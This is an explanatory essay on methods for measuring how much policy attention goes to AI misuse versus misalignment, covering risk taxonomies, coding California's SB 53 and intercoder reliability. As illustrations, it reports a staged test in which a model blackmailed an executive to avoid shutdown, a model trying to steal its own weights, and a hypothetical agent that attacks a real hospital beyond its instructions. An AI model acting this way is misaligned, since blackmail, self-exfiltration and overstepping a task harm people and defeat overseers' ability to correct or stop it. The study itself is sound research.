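# Measuring relative policy attention to AI misuse and misalignment

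## The claim and the quantities that would test it

Policy attention is the words, legal duties, money, staff and speaking time that public bodies give to a subject. Governments that write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) divide their attention among several risks, usually including misuse (people doing harm with AI systems) and misalignment (AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who build or use them). Some people who work on AI policy think that concern about misuse leaves too little room for concern about misalignment. Researchers can test that view using laws, strategy documents, budgets and hearing transcripts if they decide beforehand what to count and what the totals could prove.

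### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with an AI system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed an AI system designed to find therapeutic molecules. The system generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known ones. A group that did the same to make a weapon would be misusing the system.

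An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example from a test by the AI company Anthropic. A model in a simulated company read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the shutdown. This was not misuse, because no user wanted the blackmail. CSIS stresses that this was a staged stress test and provides little evidence about ordinary use.

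Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In another Anthropic test that CSIS describes, a model sometimes tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a model got a working copy of itself onto machines its developer could not reach, switching off the original would no longer stop it, and control would be lost. Misalignment is one possible cause. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds a second, the "pure malfunction", in which a system fails without being misaligned.

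These definitions are not fully settled. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on loss of control and found that some definitions include failures that already occur, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent systems. A US Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines the term broadly. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" as including a system that acts contrary to instructions or pursues goals its designers did not intend, which is close to the definition of misalignment above. Two people counting the same bill could therefore put the same clause in different categories.

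Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, sorts disasters by who wanted them. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it but its creators did not. In an accident, error caused it and those in power did not want it. Grace doubts that these categories help much with specific scenarios, which makes it difficult to count scenarios by category. Borderline cases therefore need their own written rules.

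### Who makes the crowding-out claim, and who disputes it

The claim is that attention to misuse crowds out attention to misalignment, meaning that misalignment gets less attention than it would have if misuse had received less. Published statements tend to be somewhat weaker than this.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes closest to making the claim. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he objects to people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) but talk to officials about other things, such as terrorists making bioweapons with ChatGPT. He writes that he has watched acquaintances do this for years and that it has produced nothing he thinks would prevent superintelligence. He argues that the approach is dishonest and probably unnecessary, that time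 may be short, and that the remedies differ. He grants that the remedies overlap somewhat, but says measures suited to AI-enabled bioterrorism would not deal with superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he calls such softened communication "useless at best" because it fails to direct attention to what he regards as the real problem.

This is an argument about what advocates choose to say. It would show crowding out within government only if the officials who heard about bioweapons did less about misalignment than they otherwise would have, and Soares has no measurement of that. One of his anecdotes suggests the opposite. When guests at a dinner raised AI-assisted terrorism, an elected official answered that he was far more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out. The softer topic, terrorism, had not displaced the harder one in his mind, though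 one dinner is very little evidence.

*A case for courage* also describes a disagreement over tactics between Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had wanted the bill to mention extinction explicitly. After the bill was vetoed, the friend concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that both of them took the episode as support for what they already believed.

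CSIS makes a milder complaint. In its introduction, it says that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse and have begun to address it, but are less aware of misalignment, which "deserves more attention". It doesn't claim that awareness of misuse causes this gap, and it asks policymakers to engage more deeply with both.

Several people dispute parts of this picture. Apollo Research in effect disputes the starting point by reporting that loss of control has "rapidly become a focal point" for legislators and regulators. It cites California's Senate Bill 53, the Senate bill mentioned above and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, give evidence for both sides. Experts in their working group thought that policymakers were not generally aware of loss of control, and the institute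 thought that two tabletop exercises (simulated crises played out by participants) confirmed this. But they also take the Senate bill as a sign that policymakers now see loss of control as a genuine national security concern. Both can be true, since a few well-informed senators can write a bill on a subject most of their colleagues have never heard of.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo questions whether concern about misuse competes with concern about misalignment. He argues that an AI agent that a criminal has sent to do harm behaves much like one that has gone wrong by itself, except at the very start. The technical work therefore overlaps. Monitoring users for misuse requires much of the same machinery as monitoring models, and finding a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model resembles finding out whether a model will switch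 to a different policy by itself. If Ngo is right, money spent against misuse partly pays for work on misalignment, and attention to both could rise together.

Others accept that misalignment gets little attention but explain it differently. *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that regulation against misalignment is outside every government's Overton window (the range of policies that politicians can back without seeming extreme). If so, misalignment would be neglected even if nobody had ever worried about misuse. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* cites administrative convenience, since cyberattacks and weapons fit existing security frameworks and clearly fall to particular agencies. The article contrasts them with social harms such as labour disruption, but the same reasoning could extend to misalignment. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential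 risk*, disagrees about priorities. He thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer and easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not a "rogue" system ever escapes control.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The debate conflates three claims. Here, *A* is the attention that misalignment receives and *U* is the attention that misuse receives, both measured in the same unit.

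**The gap claim** is that misalignment gets less attention than misuse (*A* < *U*). It is purely descriptive, and two totals from the same documents, counted under the same rules, are enough to test it. The claim needs to specify the kind of attention, because it can be true of speeches but false of laws. One existing measurement goes against it. The 2026 post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on each risk from 0 (unmentioned) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). Alignment and control averaged 1.04, the highest of eight categories, while security and conflict, the category nearest to misuse, averaged 0.73. Voluntary company policies do not explain all of the difference, because the EU AI Act alone scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict. But one person did all the scoring and chose the documents, partly for their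 relevance to the most advanced AI, and "security and conflict" is only a rough stand-in for misuse.

The **shortfall claim** is that misalignment gets less attention than it should (*A* < *A*\*, where *A*\* is the right amount). No count of documents can establish this, because *A*\* has to come from outside them. It might be based on an estimate of how much harm misalignment could do and how far extra effort would reduce it, or on a list of the measures that a competent response would contain. Setting *A*\* equal to the attention misuse gets is a poor standard, since both could be neglected. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* argues roughly that both are, saying that present governance lacks the means to prevent misuse and "barely address[es]" autonomous systems. Someone who shares Nielsen's priorities would probably set *A*\* lower than Soares does, so the two could agree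 on every count and still disagree about the shortfall.

**The crowding-out claim is that misalignment gets less attention because misuse gets more (*A* < *A*₀, where *A*₀ is the attention misalignment would have received had misuse received less).** Researchers can't observe *A*₀, so they have to estimate it. They might look for an event that raised attention to misuse for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as a large AI-assisted fraud, and check whether attention to misalignment fell below its earlier trend. They would also have to account for other factors that affect attention to both. Swoboda and colleagues offer a useful model in their analysis of the reverse complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would displace anything.

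The gap claim and the crowding-out claim do not imply each other. Suppose a committee spends six hours on misalignment and four on misuse. Misalignment gets more time, so the gap claim is false for this committee. But if the committee would have spent eight hours on misalignment without the misuse sessions, those sessions crowded out two hours. Now suppose the committee spends only one hour on misalignment because members find it implausible, and would have done the same without the misuse sessions. There is then a wide gap but no crowding out.

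### What to count

Some forms of attention take more effort or resources than others. A **mention** is a passage that names a risk, and it can be as short as a sentence. A **legal duty** requires someone to act on the risk, such as by testing a model or reporting an incident. **Money** and **staff** can be the hardest to attribute to a particular risk, because public bodies often report only totals. **Speaking time** is the number of minutes or words spent on a risk in a hearing or debate.

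These forms can differ for ordinary reasons. A strategy may name a risk that no budget line funds, because funding it would have meant taking money from something else. A single duty to test for dangerous capabilities may address both misuse and misalignment. Budgets also change more slowly than speeches. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* reports that, with scores grouped into the eight broad categories, 30% of the combinations of document and risk had only a mention, 10% had provisions, 2% had provisions with enforcement, and 58% had nothing. Most of the covered combinations would count as attention if measured by mentions, but almost none would if measured by enforceable duties.

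The UK's AI Security Institute shows the same problem within one organisation. According to eWeek, its stated remit at its launch in November 2023 ran from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists both misuse and "rogue AI" among the four main categories of risk discussed at the summit that launched it. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The letter (Kyle, 2025) leads with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a new team for criminal misuse. It raises risks from "the models themselves" only in its last substantive paragraph.

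A word count of that letter would put misuse far ahead. But eWeek reports that Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and the research areas that the AI Security Institute gives as examples do not favour misuse. Of the seven, two plainly concern misuse (cyber misuse and safeguards) and three plainly concern misalignment or loss of control (alignment, control and autonomy). Counting research areas is also a weak measure, since one area may employ forty people and another three. The institute reports £66 million in funding a year and more than 100 technical staff, but its description of itself does not break down either figure by risk.

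### Counts and shares

A count is the number of passages, pounds or minutes a risk receives. A share is that number divided by a total. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this table of invented numbers.

| Passages on AI risk (invented) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| Misalignment | 20 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Other risks | 40 (40%) | 50 (25%) |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

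Misalignment passages rose from 20 to 30, but their share fell from 20% to 15%. Someone could quote the count as evidence of growing concern or the share as evidence of neglect, but neither shows that misuse crowded out misalignment. Shares must add up to 100%, so when misuse rises from 40% to 60%, the other shares must fall by a combined 20 points, even if every risk gets more text than before. A falling share is better evidence of crowding out when the total is fixed, as in a two-hour hearing or a settled budget, than in a strategy, which can get longer.

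Each topic's share also depends on the total used to calculate it. Lawfare describes how documents from the G7 group of wealthy democracies shifted from a code of conduct centred on reducing risk, including tests for "self-replicating" models, to texts in 2024 that covered AI's benefits alongside its risks. If passages about benefits multiply while passages about risk stay the same, misuse and misalignment both lose share of the whole text but keep their shares of the text about risk. Misalignment's share of the whole text would then fall without misuse having displaced it.

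Three tools turn documents into numbers of this kind. A **corpus** is the set of documents or speeches to be analysed, such as every national AI strategy published since 2020. A **codebook** is the set of written rules that a person or language model uses to assign text to categories, such as a rule on where to put a duty that covers both risks. A **dictionary** is a fixed list of words and phrases to count as signs of a subject. A misalignment dictionary made up of "misalignment", "loss of control" and "rogue AI" would score Kyle's letter at zero, because his warning about the models themselves contains none of those phrases.

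## Deciding what counts as misuse and what as misalignment

A human reader would notice the warning in Kyle's letter that a dictionary misses, but two readers might still classify it differently. A codebook is meant to make them agree more often. Each entry needs a name, a definition, example passages that belong and near misses that don't. The near misses matter most because readers seldom disagree about clear cases.

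Researchers can base these entries on the lists of AI risks that several groups have published. Three prominent lists are useful starting points, but none divides the subject cleanly into misuse and misalignment.

### Three ready-made schemes

The most detailed classification of AI risks comes from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. Those classifications differed so much in kind that the team built two schemes, one for causes and one for harms.

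The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by three factors. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action. *Intent* is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each factor has a third option, "Other".

Counting risks with intentional human causes as misuse and risks with AI causes as misalignment looks like a shortcut. It works fairly well for misuse. Intentional human action after deployment was the most common combination in the database, at 18% of risks. It works badly for misalignment, because coders chose "AI" for anything that followed from a system's own decisions or actions, which puts a chatbot that writes something hateful in the same group as a system that disempowers humanity. Intent doesn't separate them either, since the goal in question can be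 the system's own. If a system deceives its developers to gain resources, a coder could call the risk intentional even though no person wanted that outcome.

"Other" combines two cases, and the distinction between them matters even more here. Slattery and colleagues used it both when a source left the cause unclear and when a risk fitted several options. A passage about harm caused by both criminals and rogue systems would therefore get the same entity code as a passage that doesn't identify a cause. "Other" accounts for 20% of the entity codes and 31% of the intent codes.

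The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains by the type of hazard or harm. Most misuse falls under three subdomains: 4.1 (disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale), 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) and 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation). The nearest match for misalignment is 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The misuse subdomains are not an exact fit, since 4.3 includes students who pass off AI-written essays as their own, while prompts that trick a model into unsafe answers belong to 2.2, in the privacy and security domain. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme but numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks 4.3, so merging the two datasets by number would mix weapons with fraud and plagiarism.

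The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a much shorter list. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to comply with the EU AI Act, and its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists the four "specified" systemic risks that these providers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
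- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The four risks are named after harms, and the names mostly leave the cause open. A terrorist could use a model to prepare a chemical attack, but a misaligned system could conceivably attempt one too. A propagandist could use a model to manipulate people, or the model could manipulate them on its own. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers assess systemic risks through model evaluations, monitoring after release and information about serious incidents. Each of these measures applies to all four risks, so a coder can't fairly assign it to misuse or to misalignment.

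The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to the division needed here. Its misuse category covers people who deliberately cause harm with AI, which matches the definition used here. Its malfunctions category covers systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, which is much wider than misalignment because it includes ordinary errors. A third category, systemic risks, covers the effects of widespread deployment across society and the economy. According to the report, the categories overlap and leave some risks out.

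"Systemic risk" therefore means different things in the two documents. A chemical attack that an advanced model made possible is a systemic risk under the EU code but misuse in the international report. A coder who relied on the label alone would put bioweapons and labour-market disruption in the same category.

### Why "dangerous capabilities" belongs to neither side

MIT's subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", includes misuse, misalignment and malfunction. Its definition lists abilities that could increase a system's potential for mass harm, including weapons development, cyber offence, persuasion, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself). Under this definition, the harm may come from "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system".

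The list can't be split by assigning weapons development to misuse and self-proliferation to misalignment, because the same ability can contribute to either. Slattery and colleagues describe a model that guides a human collaborator through making a weapon, and also systems that hack into military hardware and commandeer weapons themselves. A misaligned system might use persuasion to get money or access from people, and a fraudster would want a persuasive model for much the same reason. Self-copying would also be useful to a criminal who wanted malware to spread.

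How a researcher classifies 7.2 has a large effect on the results, because more than three times as many US federal documents mention 7.2 as mention 7.1 in the data of Hung and colleagues. Misalignment looks neglected if 7.2 counts as misuse, but much less so if 7.2 counts as misalignment. Anyone who compares MIT's domain 4 with its domain 7 is counting 7.2 as misalignment, perhaps without noticing, because 7.2 is in domain 7. That comparison also counts unreliable systems and opaque decisions as misalignment, since they are in the same domain.

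*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also lists dangerous capabilities separately from misuse and misalignment. But the capabilities it lists are deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency, and it puts biological and cyber risks under misuse. Its dangerous capabilities category is therefore closer to misalignment than the MIT scheme's is.

### Four codes instead of two

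A codebook for this comparison should have four codes. Before applying them, coders ask whether the passage identifies a risk of some harm that a malicious person or a misaligned system could cause. This usually excludes passages about bias, job losses or inaccurate outputs. Inaccuracy needs an explicit rule, because "behaving in ways that developers did not intend" could otherwise cover every software bug. MIT's subdomain 7.3, for systems that lack capability or robustness, provides a workable boundary. It covers a system that misreads a scan because it is bad at reading scans, whereas a system that reads the scan correctly but conceals the result, because training rewarded it for good news, is misaligned.

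The remaining passages get one of these codes:

- **Misuse**: the passage concerns only harm that people intend and use AI to cause.
- **Misalignment**: the passage concerns only systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions.
- **Dual-cause**: the passage mentions both, or describes an action or ability that fits both.
- **Cause unstated**: the passage mentions only an outcome, such as "catastrophic harm" or "threats to public safety", without any account of how it might come about.

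Coders should rely on the text itself. Slattery and colleagues coded each of their 1,612 risks as presented in the source, without guessing at intent. When coding a passage, coders should look elsewhere only for the document's own definitions. If a law defines "catastrophic risk" in one section and requires companies to assess it in another, coders should use the definition to code the duty.

Many researchers would prefer two codes, which are quicker to apply and give a simpler headline result, but using only two can lose a lot of information. In an invented example, coders read 100 passages and find 30 on misuse, 10 on misalignment, 40 dual-cause and 20 with the cause unstated.

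| What the researcher does with the 60 mixed or unclear passages (invented numbers) | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 30 | 10 |
| Assigns them all to misuse | 90 | 10 |
| Assigns them all to misalignment | 30 | 70 |
| Counts dual-cause passages for both, leaves out the rest | 70 | 50 |

The same 100 passages can show misuse ahead by nine to one or misalignment ahead by more than two to one, depending on how coders classify the passages that fall between the two. Using four codes instead of two lets a reader see how much of the result depends on that choice.

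Forcing each passage into one of two codes can also create false evidence of crowding out. A draft bill might have one clause on bioweapons and another on rogue systems, and the final version might replace both with a single duty to test for dangerous capabilities. A researcher who codes all such testing as misuse would record misalignment clauses falling from one to none, even though developers would still have to test for misalignment. If Ngo is right that work against the two risks overlaps, such mergers could be fairly common.

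One objection is that so many passages might be coded as dual-cause or unstated that researchers couldn't conclude anything about the rest. That could well happen with some laws. If it does, a researcher should report that those laws can't settle the gap claim instead of using a coding rule to settle it.

### Coding California's SB 53

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is a good test of the codes because it is short and its clauses differ. The wording is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of mostly US AI laws and policy documents at Georgetown University.

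The definition first requires that a model contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold covers only outcomes, so by itself it would be classified as "cause unstated". Three clauses then specify what the model must be doing.

**Clause (A)** covers a model that gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. It counts as misuse because the person receiving the help ordinarily wants the weapon.

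**Clause (B)** covers conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Its code is dual-cause because the conduct could result from either misuse or misalignment. A gang could launch an attack agent and stop watching it, or a company's own agent could begin extorting people unprompted, as the model did in Anthropic's staged blackmail test. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader's summary of the act, calls this category "autonomous crime". The label is fair, but "autonomous" refers to the lack of supervision and doesn't indicate whether anybody wanted the crime.

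**Clause (C)** covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It counts as misalignment because the model itself does the evading. A model that a criminal has tricked into helping him may also seem to have escaped its developer's control, but in that case the criminal did the evading.

This coding assigns one clause each to misuse, dual-cause and misalignment. With only two codes, clause (B) would have to be coded as either misuse or misalignment, and the definition would favour that side by two to one.

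The statute then excludes some risks, including those from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. Coders should leave exclusions uncoded. This one mostly limits clause (A), so counting it as another passage about misuse would increase the law's measured attention to misuse even though it narrows what the law covers.

### Rulings on hard cases

**Capability testing** is dual-cause unless the text ties it to only misuse or only misalignment. For example, a duty to check whether users can get a model to help with a weapon is about misuse, while a duty to check whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that it is not being monitored is about misalignment. SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. That duty is dual-cause because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers both.

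**Incident reporting** is coded by type of incident. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", generally within 15 days. Harm from a catastrophic risk is again dual-cause because of how the statute defines that risk. A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls is misalignment. The statute covers this only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit. "Loss of control" that causes death or injury is coded as cause unstated, since a saboteur, a malfunction or a misaligned model could each cause it.

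Some researchers will dislike that last ruling because it excludes passages that many readers would code as misalignment. Coders can flag every passage that mentions loss of control, whatever its code, so that anyone who disagrees can move the flagged passages to misalignment and recalculate.

The remaining kind of incident is death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of, a model's weights. **Theft of model weights** doesn't strictly meet the definition of misuse, because the thief has not yet used the model to harm anyone. But when a safety law requires protection against thieves, the main worry is presumably what they would do with the model, so coders should treat such a duty as misuse. They should code text about a model copying itself as misalignment, and leave out provisions that only protect trade secrets. SB 53's incident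 definition doesn't specify who or what does the copying, so it is dual-cause. Its separate duty to secure unreleased weights concerns transfer "by internal or external parties", which most naturally means people, so that duty is misuse.

**Autonomous weapons** usually count as misuse. Slattery and colleagues put them in 4.2, reasoning that the risk mostly comes from deliberate decisions by the humans who control them, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists them under misuse. Slattery and colleagues add that these weapons can fail or escape control and cause harm their operators never intended. A passage about a drone picking targets against its operators' orders should therefore count as misalignment, while a passage about a drone whose sensors simply fail describes a malfunction and should count as neither. A defence ministry's plan to buy drones should also count as neither, unless it treats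 them as a danger.

The last case is **an AI agent that exceeds its instructions during a cyber test**. Suppose a company tells an agent to break into a practice network and the agent goes on to attack a real hospital's server. This is coded as misalignment because nobody intended an attack on the hospital, though a coder using MIT's domain taxonomy might choose 4.2 because the harm is a cyberattack. If the testers listed the hospital's address as a target by mistake, the passage counts as neither misuse nor misalignment, because the agent did as it was told and the cause was human error. If a minister responds to the incident by calling for stronger hospital cybersecurity and doesn't mention how the attack started, that statement is coded as "cause unstated".

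### Choosing the unit

Coders also need to know how much text gets one code. The main options are the whole document, the provision (a numbered part of a law) and the sentence.

Hung and colleagues report a score for each whole document on every MIT subdomain: 1 if the risk is absent, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph long. A document can score above 1 on both 4.2 and 7.1, which avoids a forced choice between them. Under their rules, a document that describes governance structures doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how those structures might fail. By the same reasoning, a law that creates an AI oversight office doesn't cover misalignment unless it describes something the systems might do. Language models apply this sort of rule imperfectly, according to the MIT AI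 Risk Repository's website.

Counting whole documents, however, hides how much of each document is about misuse and how much is about misalignment. A hypothetical law with 20 provisions on misuse and one on misalignment would count once for each topic, while counting provisions would give a ratio of 20 to 1.

SB 53 is a real example of this effect. The table gives codes for three lists in the statute: the three clauses of the catastrophic-risk definition, the four kinds of critical safety incident, and the ten subjects that a large developer's published safety framework must address. Of the ten subjects, five mention catastrophic risks or critical safety incidents, one is the duty to secure model weights, and four mention no risk directly, such as internal governance practices.

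| Unit | Misuse | Misalignment | Dual-cause | Cause unstated | No risk mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole act (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbered item (17) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Sentences are a poor unit here because each list is grammatically one long sentence. A program that splits text at full stops would create a different problem, because the drafters put a full stop after every item. It would separate clause (C), for example, from the threshold that gives the clause its meaning. Sentences work better for speeches and strategy documents.

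For laws, the numbered item is usually the best unit to code. A researcher can add items up to get a result for the whole act, but can't recover the items from a single code for the act. The drawback is that drafters repeat themselves. Five of the eight dual-cause items in the table come from the framework list, and all five rely on the same two defined terms. Reporting definitions and duties separately helps keep a wordy list of duties from dominating the results.

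### Checking that two coders agree

Once the rules exist, at least two people should apply them separately to the same passages. The percentage of passages on which they agree can be a very misleading check when one category is rare. If only a few passages in a hundred concern misalignment, two coders who missed all of them would still agree almost perfectly.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this by comparing the coders' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

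*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement. With two coders and unordered categories, it is simply the share of passages to which they gave different codes. *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the codes and dealt them out to the passages at random:

*D*ₑ = 1 − Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the total number of codes, which is twice the number of passages when there are two coders. *n*ₖ is the number of times the coders used category *k*, and the sum is over all categories. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

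In this invented example, two coders read 100 passages, and neither uses the dual-cause code.

| Invented numbers | B: misuse | B: misalignment | B: cause unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: misuse** | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: misalignment** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **A: cause unstated** | 0 | 2 | 45 |

The coders agree on 96 passages out of 100. Alpha for the whole table is about 0.92, which looks excellent.

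If every passage is treated as either misalignment or not, the coders still agree on 96 passages, so *D*ₒ is still 0.04. Of the 200 codes, 6 are misalignment and 194 are something else, so expected disagreement is 1 − (6 × 5 + 194 × 193) / (200 × 199), or about 0.0585. Alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0585, or about 0.32, because chance alone would have produced only slightly more disagreement than the coders did.

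Each coder found three misalignment passages, but they agreed on only one, so comparing their totals would not have revealed the disagreement. A study of misuse and misalignment should therefore report alpha for each code as well as for the whole scheme.

Alpha is also unstable when a category is this rare. If the coders had agreed that one of the four disputed passages was misalignment, alpha would have risen from 0.32 to about 0.56. A better test includes extra passages that seem likely to concern misalignment, so that the result depends on more than a handful of cases. The researcher should say that alpha from such a sample isn't the alpha for the full corpus. All four disputed passages are on the border between misalignment and "cause unstated", so the coders should rewrite the rule that separates those two categories and then test it on passages they haven't seen.

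## Counting risks in laws and strategy documents

The choice of documents can change the result as much as the coding rules. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite rankings, mostly because they counted different things. Hung and colleagues found that US federal documents mention misuse several times as often as misalignment, while the previously mentioned study of 21 laws, declarations and company policies gave its highest average score to alignment and control.

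### Choosing the corpus

A researcher should first decide whose attention to measure. Even failed bills are good evidence of what interests members of Congress. Only binding rules show what AI companies have to do, and these include state laws such as California's SB 53, which a corpus of federal documents will miss.

The rule for including documents also must not depend on what the researcher plans to count. A search for "AI safety" will probably return documents that discuss misalignment more than most do, and so overstate how much attention it gets. A search for "national security" would favour misuse in the same way. It is safer to use every document on a list that somebody else compiled for a broader purpose, or a random sample from that list.

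AGORA comes fairly close to being such a list. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues write in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that they created it because AI laws and standards were emerging rapidly and people lacked shared concepts for describing them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research programme behind the MIT taxonomy, the archive is meant for legal texts, technical standards and similar documents that deal with AI "directly and substantively". Documents are included because they are about AI, whether they concern bioweapons or scholarships.

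Hung and colleagues say AGORA includes most federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020 and most executive orders. It also includes agency documents "of interest", which leaves more room for judgement. It can't include classified documents, which might well discuss cyberattacks and weapons more than public ones do.

Hung and colleagues narrowed this archive of more than 1,000 documents to the 684 that apply to US jurisdictions, come from federal authorities and had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They didn't filter for duplicates, which can matter in a corpus of proposals. Members of Congress often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and again in the next Congress if it fails, so one text can appear several times. A researcher could keep every copy, treating repeated introduction as a sign of attention, or keep only one. Reporting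 both results takes little extra work.

### Misuse and misalignment in 684 federal documents

Hung and colleagues measured the breadth and depth of coverage for each of the 24 MIT subdomains. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents with "good coverage", the top score on their three-point scale. A language model assigned the scores, so every figure includes some classification error.

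| Subdomain, as Hung and colleagues name it | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| 4.2 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| 4.3 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
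| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |

All three misuse subdomains (4.1 to 4.3) are mentioned much more often than 7.1, the nearest match for misalignment. For example, federal documents mention disinformation and surveillance 3.4 times as often as 7.1. The ratio rises to 5 to 1 among documents with good coverage, because documents that mention disinformation or surveillance are more likely to set out measures against it than those that mention 7.1.

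The difference in depth depends on a few documents. If four of the 28 documents with minimal coverage of subdomain 7.1 had been detailed enough for the top score, its depth would have risen from 26% to 37%, close to the figures for misuse. Hung and colleagues advise caution about the depth of rarely mentioned subjects and flag subdomains that appear in 34 documents or fewer. Subdomain 7.1 appears in 38, just above that cutoff. The difference in breadth is much more robust, since another 74 documents would have to mention 7.1 for it to match even the least-mentioned misuse subdomain.

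The gap claim therefore holds for this corpus, at least for mentions. But the risk federal documents mention most often is 2.2, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, with 332 documents. Some of these would count as misuse under a broader definition, since they concern people who attack or manipulate AI systems. Another 261 documents mention 7.3, systems that are unreliable or not capable enough. Misalignment ties for 17th out of 24 with toxic content and environmental harm. If another subject has displaced misalignment, these figures give no particular reason to suspect misuse over reliability. They also combine six years into one total, so they can't show whether attention to misalignment fell as attention to misuse rose.

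Subdomain 7.1 may miss some text about loss of control, because the definition of subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", also includes AI systems that make decisions which diminish human control. 64 documents mention subdomain 5.2. Much of that text is probably about people handing decisions to software, but a researcher would have to read the documents to be sure.

### Two readings of the cyberattack figure

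In an appendix, Hung and colleagues list each subdomain's name with a definition under it, but two of the pairs are mismatched. The definition of cyberattacks and weapons appears under the name for fraud and scams, and vice versa. Either the names or the definitions are in the wrong order.

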